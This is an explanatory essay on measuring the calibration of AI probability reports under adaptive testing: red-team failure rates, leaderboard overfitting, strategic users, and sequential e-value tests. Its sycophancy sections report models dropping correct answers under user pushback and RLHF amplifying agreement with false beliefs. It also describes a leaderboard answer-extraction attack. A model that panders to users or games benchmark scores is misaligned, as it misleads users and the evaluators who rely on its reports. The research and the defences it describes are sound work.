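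Humanity's First Exam measures reliability and doesn't ask models for their confidence, but it does report how often their wrong answers expressed doubt. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases where they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. These rates don't show which company's models best signal their errors, because there is no count of how often they hedged when they were right. If a model also hedged in 39% of its correct answers, its hedging wouldn't help a reader tell which answers were wrong.

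### A tester who follows up on mistakes

All these designers published a fixed set of questions. A *red team* looks for a model's failures so that its developer can fix them, and often chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. When the model makes a mistake, the team asks related questions to find out how far the problem extends.

Dawid's theorem implies that choosing questions this way doesn't spoil the long-run calibration of a correctly informed reporter who works from the same record as the tester. But many language models start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

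Suppose a model is right about everything in 900 topics and wrong about everything in another 100. It can't distinguish the two groups, so it gives 90% confidence for every answer. A tester asks one question about each topic, then 50 more about each of the 100 topics where the model was wrong. The model gives 90% confidence for all 5,000 follow-up answers, and every one is wrong. A reporter that kept track of the first mistake in each topic would have lowered its confidence. Unlike the examiners who reward a lie with easier questions, this tester reacts to wrong answers, so the model can't avoid the follow-up questions by stating a different confidence.

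Testers can also mislead themselves by using the same answers both to find a model's worst category and to estimate its failure rate there. Suppose a model fails on 5% of questions in every category, and a tester tries 20 questions in each of 200 categories. The worst category will usually show four or five failures, a rate of 20% or 25%. The tester might report that the model is weak in that category, but its failure rate on new questions there would still be 5%.

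### When exact scores give away the answers

The mathematical study of this problem is called *adaptive data analysis*. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers an analyst who repeatedly queries a fixed sample and uses each result to choose the next query. The results gradually reveal accidental features of the sample, and the analyst may draw a conclusion that holds only for that sample.

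For example, suppose a leaderboard competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and the organizers report the exact score of every submission. The following attack, adapted from Blum and Hardt (2015), *The Ladder*, doesn't require the competitor to read any of the questions.

1. Submit 400 answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin.
2. Reverse every sheet that scored below 50%, so that each "yes" becomes "no" and each "no" becomes "yes".
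3. For each question, submit the answer that appears on most of the resulting sheets.

A random sheet typically scores within about 1.6 points of 50%. After the reversals, the sheets are right 51.3% of the time on average. So about 205 of the 400 sheets, give or take 10, are right on any one question, and the majority is right with a probability of 69%. The competitor's final score is therefore about 69%, although they know nothing and would get 50% on new questions. Submitting the best of the 400 random sheets would have given only about 55%.

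Adding random noise to the reported scores makes the attack much weaker. If each score is typically off by 5 points, the competitor often reverses the wrong sheets, and the majority answers are right only about 56% of the time. The noise also makes an honest competitor's score less exact.

The best amount of noise depends on the number of submissions. With n questions, k submissions and noise of size σ, the attack gains roughly √k/(nσ), and the noise causes an error of σ. The two are equal when σ is k^(1/4)/√n. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that suitable noise keeps the error to about this size against every adaptive analyst, apart from logarithmic factors.

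Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, protects a leaderboard by revealing less. It announces a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 8 points, the announced score would almost certainly not change after the first of the 400 random sheets, so the competitor would learn nothing from the rest. But a real improvement of 3 points would also go unannounced.

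The table gives the error rates for these methods, ignoring constants, with examples for a test of 10,000 questions.

| Method | Error grows like | 1,000 submissions | 1 million submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, all submissions fixed in advance | √(ln k / n) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Exact scores, adaptive submissions | √(k / n) | 0.32 | No useful limit |
| Noisy scores, adaptive submissions | k^(1/4) / √n | 0.06 | 0.32 |
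| The Ladder, best score only | (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3) | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Most competitors aren't trying to extract the answers, and the damage seems small in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public test data. Still, a developer who compares thousands of model versions on the same benchmark and publishes the best result is doing a mild form of this extraction.

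### What a red team's failure rate means

The failure rate a red team finds depends on which questions it tests. Suppose 0.1% of real questions to a medical assistant concern drug doses for infants, and the assistant gets 30% of these wrong but 0.1% of everything else. If a red team suspects the problem and devotes 800 of its 1,000 tests to infant doses, it will find a failure rate of about 24%, whereas the rate in ordinary use is 0.13%.

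If the team records how it chose its tests, it can correct for this by weighting each result by the question type's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. In this example, each result on infant doses gets a weight of 0.00125, and every other result gets a weight of about 5. The corrected rate is right on average but very unreliable. It will be about 0.03% if none of the 200 other tests shows a failure and about 0.5% if one does. Most failures in real use come from the ordinary questions the team hardly tested. When testers follow their intuition from one question to the next, nobody knows the probabilities the correction requires.

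A red team's failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a deployed system will fail. But one confirmed failure proves that the system can fail, and random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. At that rate, a system with 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day. If 10,000 random tests show no failures, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, the usual 95% upper limit. A red team that finds no failures doesn't provide such a limit, because its tests aren't a random sample.

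The model's apparent mistakes also need checking. When Kelly and colleagues had a second AI model review the wrong answers on their test, it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct.

Comparing the results of two independent red teams gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. If one team finds 50 failures, the other finds 40, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second team has found one fifth of the first team's failures. If it also found one fifth of all failures, there are about 200 in total, including about 120 that neither team found. The estimate will be too low if some failures are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. Models that share mistakes cause the same problem.

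Another approach is to estimate the probability that each test question produces the unwanted behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions. They used this pattern to forecast rare behavior for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The forecasts still depend on the test questions resembling the ones people will ask.

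### Training on failures

Developers also train models on the failures they collect. This can fix the mistakes, but the collection overstates how often the model is wrong. If a developer adjusts model A's confidence using only its 100 errors, the model will learn to report 0% confidence. It would still be right on 90% of the original 1,000 questions, so its Brier score on them would rise from 0.09 to 0.90. If the developer instead adds a second copy of the 100 errors to the full set, the model will learn to report about 82%, which is still too low for ordinary use. A hospital makes a similar mistake when it retrains its alarm on treated patients.

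Training on hard examples can also make a model more overconfident. *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) compared models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either ordinary examples or examples that people had written to fool an earlier model. Accuracy did not clearly differ, but the model trained only on the adversarial examples was considerably more overconfident, especially when the right answer was ambiguous.

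They had suspected that the way people collect such data might cause problems. Searching for examples on which a person and a model disagree can produce too many ambiguous ones, while keeping only those on which several people agree can leave too few. A model that rarely sees ambiguous examples during training has little opportunity to learn when to be unsure. In their experiments, combining adversarial and ordinary examples reduced the overconfidence.

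Results for accuracy are also mixed. According to Phang and colleagues, earlier studies found that models trained on adversarial examples did better on other adversarial tests but worse on data from different sources, although training over many rounds of collection gave better results. To keep a model's confidence accurate, a developer therefore needs to mix ordinary questions with the failures in known proportions and check the result on a separate set of ordinary questions.

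## Users who adjust to an AI's stated probabilities

Test designers look for a model's mistakes, but most users adjust to its stated probabilities to get something they want, such as a loan, a promising plan or agreement. Some of these adjustments can worsen the track record of a model that made no mistake, while others expose an existing fault.

### Applicants who copy the safe ones

Suppose a lender's AI predicts defaults from a single feature, such as having a savings account. Of 100 applicants with an account, 10 will default, and of 100 without one, 30 will. The AI correctly reports 10% and 30%. Applicants learn this, and half of the second group open an account, but their default rate stays at 30%. The AI now reports 10% for 150 people, of whom 10 + 15 = 25 default, a rate of 16.7%. Unlike the doctors who treat patients after a warning, these applicants have changed the AI's input but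 not the outcome it predicts.

A reporter who expects this can no longer truthfully say 10%. Suppose the share of the second group who open an account is proportional to the gap between the two reports, and is one half when the gap is 20 points. The truthful report for people with an account is then a fixed point at 15.4%. About 37 people open an account, and the resulting group of 137 defaults at that rate. The report is calibrated again, but the feature has lost more than half its predictive value. The Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.155, compared with 0.16 for a lender who reports 20% for everyone.

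*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies the problem for yes-or-no decisions. The opening example is a school that admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books. In the formal game, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" may then pay to change their features. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

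The Contestant, here a family, values acceptance at 1 and rejection at −1, so it will pay anything less than 2 to be accepted. Suppose each book costs 0.05 and the school wants families who started with at least 100. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, so the school should require 139. A family that started with 99 won't apply enough money to reach that number, because the 40 books it needs would cost 2. Every decision is then correct, but families that started with 100 to 138 have to buy books that nobody will read.

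This works because all families pay the same price for books. If some paid less, no single threshold would separate the two groups. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broad class of simple costs, but prove that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find even a rule that no small change would improve.

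Practical cases may be easier. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier when spammers adapted only a little, even if its assumptions about how hard it was to adapt were only roughly right. Lenders often prefer to keep their rules secret, but rules leak, and outsiders can work them out from the decisions.

### How much an opponent can gain

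A reporter who keeps learning can limit the damage without knowing anyone's costs. Suppose an AI forecasts each day the probability that a customer will cheat a shop, and the shop checks the customer whenever the forecast is 20% or more. Cheating earns the customer $1 if the shop doesn't check and nothing if it does.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the customer cheats on at most 20% of the unchecked days in the long run, so they can't average more than 20 cents a day. They can get close to that by cheating at random on 19% of days, since the forecasts will settle near 19% and the shop won't check. If the AI always forecast 10%, the customer could make a dollar every day.

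The 20 cents is the game's *Stackelberg value*, the most the customer could earn by publicly committing to a rate of cheating and letting the shop respond in its own interest. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) prove in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* that, in general, a player whose opponent acts on calibrated forecasts of the player's behavior can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. With a suitable learning method, the player can earn that much even without knowing at first what the opponent wants. The theorem also covers repeated versions of the book game.

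The forecasts only need to be right on average within each group of forecasts that leads to the same action. Here, the two groups are forecasts below 20% and forecasts of 20% or more. This requirement is much easier to meet in complicated games than calibration at every number.

Forecasts can be calibrated over the whole record but miscalibrated for long stretches of it. If the customer behaves for 1,000 days and then cheats for 200, a constant 17% forecast of cheating is calibrated in hindsight. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang therefore construct forecasts that are approximately calibrated over every interval, with an error that shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the interval's length. Forecasts that adjust quickly also help the opponent find the best strategy sooner.

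### Acting only on the best-looking report

Users can also choose which reports to act on, without changing the facts being estimated. Suppose a manager asks an AI to estimate the value of ten projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. All ten are worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, so the manager should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate by that amount. With three projects, the expected shortfall is 0.85.

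Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that it can never be a blessing. Let V be the estimates and μ the true values, and write *top* for the project with the highest estimate and *best* for the one with the highest true value. Then

V_top − μ_top ≥ V_best − μ_best,

because V_top is at least V_best and μ_top is at most μ_best. The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative.

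Larger differences between the projects weaken the curse. If three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the right one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler traced to a simulation error in their 2007 *Correction*.) Shared errors also do less harm. If every estimate assumes the same overly optimistic oil price, all of them may be too high, but the assumption doesn't make one project look better than another.

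When an AI's probability reports contain random error, the highest of them is likely to be too high. If each of ten plans has a 50% chance of success and the AI's reports scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest report averages about 65%, though that plan still has only a 50% chance of success.

This resembles a benchmark made of a model's errors, but here the gap shows a real fault in the AI's reports. The manager chose using only the reports, before anyone knew the outcomes, so by Dawid's theorem the choice can't explain a lasting gap. The AI's 65% was too high whether or not anyone acted on it. Its reports were *unbiased*, meaning that they averaged 50% for plans with a 50% chance of success. Calibration instead requires that plans given 65% succeed 65% of the time.

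Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone has made an estimate. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. Half the variance in the estimates is then noise, so the AI should report half of each raw estimate. The highest of ten raw estimates averages 2.18, so the AI's report for that project averages 1.09. The project's true value also averages 1.09, so the curse is gone.

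This works because each report is the expected true value given all the estimates, E[μ | V]. The manager's choice depends only on those estimates, so it adds no information beyond what the report is based on. If the manager also used private knowledge, the choice could make a truthful reporter look wrong, as informed traders do.

The prior has to be right. If the AI wrongly assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 2, it keeps 80% of each raw estimate and reports 1.74 for a project worth 1.09. Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get the correct distribution. One answer is to estimate it from the options themselves with a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, identifies this kind of analysis in Smith and Winkler's article. If ten estimates with errors of size 1 differ from each other by only about 1, there is little sign of real differences,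 and the reports should all move close to the average. With only ten options, the estimate of the distribution is rough. For online experiments, where companies often use the same data to choose a change and to measure its benefit, Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a method that is less sensitive to the choice of prior.

### Pushing back and asking again

A user can cause the same curse with a single question by asking it repeatedly and keeping the highest answer. If an AI's answers scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest of ten answers will be about 75% on average.

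If an AI revises its reported probability honestly, and only in response to real evidence, a user who ends the conversation at a number they like doesn't harm its calibration, unless they know something the AI doesn't. Suppose the AI starts at 60% and the user keeps supplying evidence until the report reaches either 80% or 0%. The report will reach 80% in three quarters of such conversations, and the event will happen in 80% of those, which gives the original 60% overall. If the report can move without evidence, stopping at a welcome number can harm calibration.

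In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models adjust to another model's answer and stated accuracy. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B model 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. They then told Gemma what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy. They took Gemma's confidence from its internal scores for the two answers instead of asking it for a number.

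If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so the confidence should stay at 80%. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer and its initial confidence was below about 77%, it switched answers more than half the time after such advice. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far.

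Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 39% of the time when it was visible. Seeing that answer without any advice made Gemma overconfident by 21 points.

A user's opinion can be evidence, however, so some movement may be rational. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, controlled for this by comparing "I believe" with the same opinion from a named third person. They asked models for percentages on matters such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the third person would move a report of 50% to 65% for Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but only to 52% for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement came from mentioning an opinion at all, whoever held it. The control isn't perfect, since a user might know more about the matter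 than a stranger.

Most users never ask for a percentage. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, therefore had two other AI models judge what probability an ordinary reply expresses. They tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, using prompts that ranged from skeptical to credulous, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. A score of 20 means the belief expressed in the reply moves a fifth as far as the user's, measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The replies in the table are for a user who seems 80% sure of a claim the model would otherwise put at 50%.

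| Model | Score in conversation | Reply | Score on instructions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 60% | 70 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 56% | 65 | 71% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 55% | 34 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 52% | 18 | 56% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 52% | 17 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 50% | 19 | 57% |

The instructions are tasks that take a claim for granted, such as a doctor's request for a report supporting discharge because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth clearly matters to the user. Changing the AI judge that scores the replies hardly affects the ranking, but it shifts the instruction scores by 6 to 34 points. A low score doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that ignored all evidence would also get zero.

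Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of pushing back from the effect of suggesting an answer. The experiment included 81 trivia questions that Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Plausible wrong answers also persuaded the model, so a user who persists mostly gets back whatever answer they name.

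Qwen's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy was steady or rising. After one more message from the user, the calibration error of its stated confidence had fallen too, but an overconfident model can improve in this way without learning anything. Tran also asked the model whether its current answer was true and measured the probability of "true". When the user had talked it out of a correct answer, that probability fell by 0.85 on average, which suggests that the model had given in without being convinced.

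### How ratings reward agreement

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer to hear that they are right. Suppose the true probability is p, the user believes u, and the model's penalty is a mixture of the Brier score and the squared distance from the user's belief:

(1 − w)(r − y)² + w(r − u)².

The model's best report is (1 − w)p + wu. If p is 30%, u is 80% and w is only 0.2, its best report is 40%.

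In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human preferences increases agreement with false beliefs. In the usual method, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training then scales each answer's probability in proportion to e^(βR), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Agreement increases exactly when the average value of e^(βR) is higher for answers that agree with the false belief than for answers that correct it.

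Even a slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model agree with false beliefs more often. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer ln 1.5 higher. Training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, which raises its frequency to 39%. With β = 5, the frequency rises to 76%.

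To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to each question in a set. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the rest. The reward models therefore favored correction on most questions, but they would still have reinforced the mistakes of a large minority of these users.

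Users who get agreement may also become more confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. A GPT model's default behavior made them less likely to find it and more confident in their answers. If users return with a stronger opinion, a model that shifts its probabilities toward their opinions will shift them further.

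Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. Developers would need to detect endorsement reliably, which is difficult when an answer only hints at it.

Atwell and colleagues instead trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on those of its own reports that came closest to Bayes' rule. After training, the model largely stopped favoring the user's opinion but started deferring to a named person's. Attributing an opinion to the user rather than to a named person would have raised a report of 50% to 76% before training, and only to 53% afterward. But the named person's opinion, which had made almost no difference before training, would now have raised 50% to 66%.

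## How to tell an adaptive trap from genuine miscalibration

A truthful reporter can end up with a bad record in any of the seven environments described so far, and so can an overconfident one. The table compares the environments by what information reaches them before they act, because this largely determines which measures are misleading and which test can detect the trap.

| Case | What the environment sees before it acts | Is there a truthful report? | Measure that misleads | Test that exposes the trap |
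|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow adversary | The current forecast | No | Brier score and calibration error | Hide some forecasts from the adversary |
| Examiner who rewards lies | Past reports | Yes | Total Brier score | Add questions written before any report |
| Bank run | The published forecast | Yes, three of them | Brier score, which favors a false forecast | Publish some forecasts and seal others |
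| Hospital alarm | The current forecast | Yes, if it states the treatment it assumes | Calibration error and AUC once staff respond to alarms | Withhold some alarms at random |
| Informed traders | The posted odds and often the answer | Yes | Profit, and calibration on accepted bets | Score every forecast, traded or not |
| Test built from errors | Past answers and the answer key | Yes | Calibration error on the questions kept | Ask a random sample of unfiltered questions |
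| Applicants who copy safe ones | Past reports | Yes, if it allows for the copying | The record from before the copying began | Change which feature counts and see whether applicants follow |

The table leaves out the manager who picks the highest of ten estimates, because that manager's disappointment comes from a real fault in the estimates.

### A test that allows for adaptive questions

The first step is to check for miscalibration. If only the refinement part of the Brier score is large, there is none.

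Suppose a reporter gave 80% to each of 200 events, and only 130 happened instead of the expected 160. The reporter objects that the examiner studied its past answers and kept moving to its weakest subjects. Dawid's theorem shows that such selection can't explain a gap that lasts forever. For a finite record, Azuma's inequality, a result about sums of fair bets, limits how likely such selection alone is to produce a gap this large.

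Let S be the sum of n errors (outcome minus report), each of which averages zero for a truthful reporter, whatever came before. Each error also lies in a range of length 1, here from −0.8 to 0.2. For any such error and any number λ, the average of e^(λ × error) is at most e^(λ²/8), so the average of e^(λS) is at most e^(nλ²/8). The chance that S reaches s is then at most e^(nλ²/8 − λs), which is smallest when λ = 4s/n. Counting errors in both directions,

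P(|S| ≥ s) ≤ 2e^(−2s²/n).

With s = 30 and n = 200, the bound is 2e^(−9), or about 0.00025. An evaluator who picked the worst of ten groups of reports should multiply this by ten, which still gives only 0.0025. When every report is exactly 80%, the true probability of a shortfall this large is much smaller, about one in two million, but Azuma's inequality also works for reports that vary.

The examiner's adaptation therefore doesn't excuse this record by itself. It could if whoever chose the questions knew something about the answers that the reporter didn't, if the current report affected the outcome, or if someone dropped questions after seeing how they turned out. A faulty answer key could also produce the gap without any adaptation.

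### Checking after every question

The calculation assumes that the evaluator decided in advance to stop at 200 questions. People often check results as they come in and stop when they see something striking. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. If the evaluator applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that, over an endless stream of forecasts, such a test will eventually give a false alarm even if the model is stable.

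A betting game avoids this problem. A skeptic who suspects that events given 80% happen only 70% of the time starts with $1 and bets against the reporter at the reporter's odds. Each event that happens multiplies the skeptic's money by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and each event that doesn't happen multiplies it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If 80% is correct, the bet is fair, because 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1. If only 130 of 200 events happen, the $1 grows to about $61,000.

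Statisticians call the skeptic's running fortune a *test martingale* and its value at any moment an *e-value*. More generally, an e-value is any quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Jean Ville published an inequality in 1939 which implies that a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The skeptic can therefore check after every question and stop at any time while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If events given 80% really happen 65% of the time, the skeptic typically reaches $20 after about 55 questions.

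*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops calibration tests, based on e-values, that don't require a fixed number of forecasts. In the paper's simulations, they detected miscalibration about as well as older tests that do.

In general, each outcome multiplies the skeptic's money by 1 + λ(r − y), where r is the report, y is the outcome, and the skeptic sets λ before seeing y. In the example λ is 0.625. The test is stricter if the skeptic can base λ on anything known in advance, such as the question's subject. A reporter who says 80% for everything might be right on 95% of history questions and 65% of chemistry questions. With equal numbers of each, this reporter looks calibrated, but a skeptic who bets only on chemistry will make money over time. *Bet on Features* (2026) therefore treats calibration on average as the weakest requirement and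 calibration given all known features as the strongest.

A skeptic who doesn't know where the fault lies can split the dollar evenly among ten subjects. If the stake on one subject grows 61,000-fold, the total is still over $6,000, even if the other nine stakes are lost.

Multiplying the bets no longer works when outcomes arrive late, according to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026). Someone who forecasts the weather ten days ahead always has several forecasts open, and one unexpected storm can make many of them wrong at once. One remedy is to run ten separate series of bets, each on every tenth forecast, then average the ten fortunes and require a higher threshold before raising an alarm. For a false-alarm rate α and forecasts made k days ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives this threshold as e × ln(k)/α.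 With α = 0.05 and k = 10, it is about 125 instead of 20.

### A general shift or a fault in the scores

A large e-value is evidence that reports and outcomes disagree, but it doesn't identify the type of error. The dates on which it rises can show where to look.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates a model's errors about how many homeowners will pay off their mortgages early from its errors about which ones will. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, so the model's forecasts may all be too low even though it distinguishes likely from unlikely cases as well as before.

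Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and depends only on which loans were repaid early. Suppose two loans have forecasts of 20% and 50%, which correspond to odds of 0.25 and 1. If exactly one borrower repays early, the chance that it is the second is 1/(0.25 + 1), or 80%. If a fall in interest rates triples both odds, the chance is 3/(0.75 + 3), still 80%. A change that multiplies every loan's odds by the same factor therefore can't trigger the test.

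Xu tested for the two errors separately on loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, covering January 2016 to August 2025. The test for a general shift exceeded its threshold of 20 in January 2018, both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The test for a serious weakening in the link between scores and repayments never exceeded the threshold for either model. However, a separate rule for detecting changes signaled a decline in the frozen model in April 2018.

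Neither result shows whether the forecasts themselves caused the change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes outside changes, such as an aging population, from those caused by using a model. Standard methods for detecting changes in data can't separate the two.

### Comparing reporters on the same questions

Another reporter's score on the same questions shows how hard they were. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives a method for tracking the difference between two forecasters' average scores, and the method remains valid however often anyone checks the difference. It requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, and it works even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing both forecasts.

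One study compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The bookmakers had the better average Brier score, but the evidence became clear only after about 10,000 games. The method tests which forecaster is better on average, which is more useful here than testing whether one is better on every question.

A valid comparison can still lead to the wrong conclusion about what a reporter should have done. The outsider who says 0% every day in the snow game beats the forecaster who says 50%, but the forecaster couldn't have done as well by saying 0%. A test built from one model's errors gives other models a similar advantage.

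To find out whether the environment is at fault, the evaluator has to start the second reporter from the beginning and let the environment react to its reports. For a filtered test, this means collecting the questions that the *second* model gets wrong and testing it on those. If it now looks as overconfident as the first model did, the filter explains much of the gap. If a second reporter with the same information does well from the start under the same rules, the first was probably at fault. This check is feasible for a benchmark or a simulated examiner, but not for a past event such as a bank crisis, which can't be rerun with a different newspaper.

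### Changing how the questions are chosen

If the evaluator suspects a filter, the most direct check is to draw questions at random from ordinary use, without looking at how any model answers them. If events the reporter gives an 80% chance now happen about 80% of the time, selection caused the gap. If they still happen 65% of the time, the reporter is overconfident. The main difficulty is finding reliable answers, and someone also has to decide what counts as ordinary use.

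Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Many described overconfidence as nearly universal, but critics replied that researchers had picked too many tricky questions, such as whether Rome or New York is farther north (Rome is). According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions at random from a natural environment.

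Sorting the results by difficulty can create the same illusion. In a common experiment, an observer watches a cloud of moving dots and judges which way it is drifting. Suppose half the trials are hard and half are easy, and the observer gets 60% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones right but can't tell which are which. An honest observer will report 77.5% confidence every time. An experimenter who sorts the trials by difficulty will then find 17.5 points of overconfidence on the hard trials and 17.5 points of underconfidence on the easy ones.

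Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* suggests that it could arise because the experimenter has information the observer lacks. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, a model that reasons by Bayes' rule shows the same effect. To test calibration, evaluators should therefore group results only by features the reporter could see.

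An evaluator can check whether an examiner's reactions affect the results by writing a list of questions before anyone reports anything and mixing them with the examiner's own. This takes little work, but the list may become dated, and the evaluator can't use it to follow up on a surprising mistake. If the reporter's probabilities don't match the observed frequencies on either set, that suggests ordinary miscalibration. If the reporter is calibrated on both sets but has a higher Brier penalty on the examiner's questions, the examiner chose harder ones. If the examiner did so because of the reporter's honest answers, the reporter was in an adaptive trap.

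A calibration gap that appears only on the examiner's questions is harder to interpret. If the examiner had seen the answer key, the way they selected questions can explain the gap. If the examiner knew only the reporter's record, the gap is a fault, because the reporter could have learned the same lessons from that record. When the reporter is a language model that starts every conversation without memory, the fault lies in the system as a whole, because its developer could have supplied the record.

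### Changing who sees the reports

The evaluator can randomly choose which forecasts to publish and which to seal, since new questions alone don't help if the reports change the outcomes. Suppose the forecasts are meant to describe what would happen without publication. If the sealed ones match the outcomes and the published ones don't, the readers' response explains the gap. If the sealed ones also miss, the reporter is miscalibrated. Forecasts meant to account for their own influence must match the outcomes after publication, so if the published ones miss, the reporter is miscalibrated even if the sealed ones match.

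Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases such an experiment needs. Their method assigns one of two predictions to each case at random and compares the outcomes. If the event happens with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the minimum number of cases in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For outcome rates of 40% and 20%, as in the hospital with the alarm, N is 41. An experiment of this size would detect the difference only about half the time, and doubling the size raises the chance to about 80%. For the sepsis alarm that lowered the average risk of death from 28% to 26.4%, N is about 5,900. An experiment smaller than N can miss a real effect.

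Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly varied where it placed recommended items. They treated the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data they found an effect for men's clothing but not for women's. The men's effect was so small that they detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000.

The random choice is necessary because a model normally gives the same number to every case with the same features. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) show in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that the effect of the report then generally can't be separated from the effect of the features. For example, if every frail patient gets a high forecast, the records contain no frail patients with a low one. Recording the forecasts is essential, and adding some randomness to them makes the separation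 possible.

Another option is to use forecasts that come in steps, such as an alarm that goes off above a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, but only those above it set off the alarm. A sharp difference in their outcomes would suggest that the alarm affects outcomes, at least for patients near the threshold.

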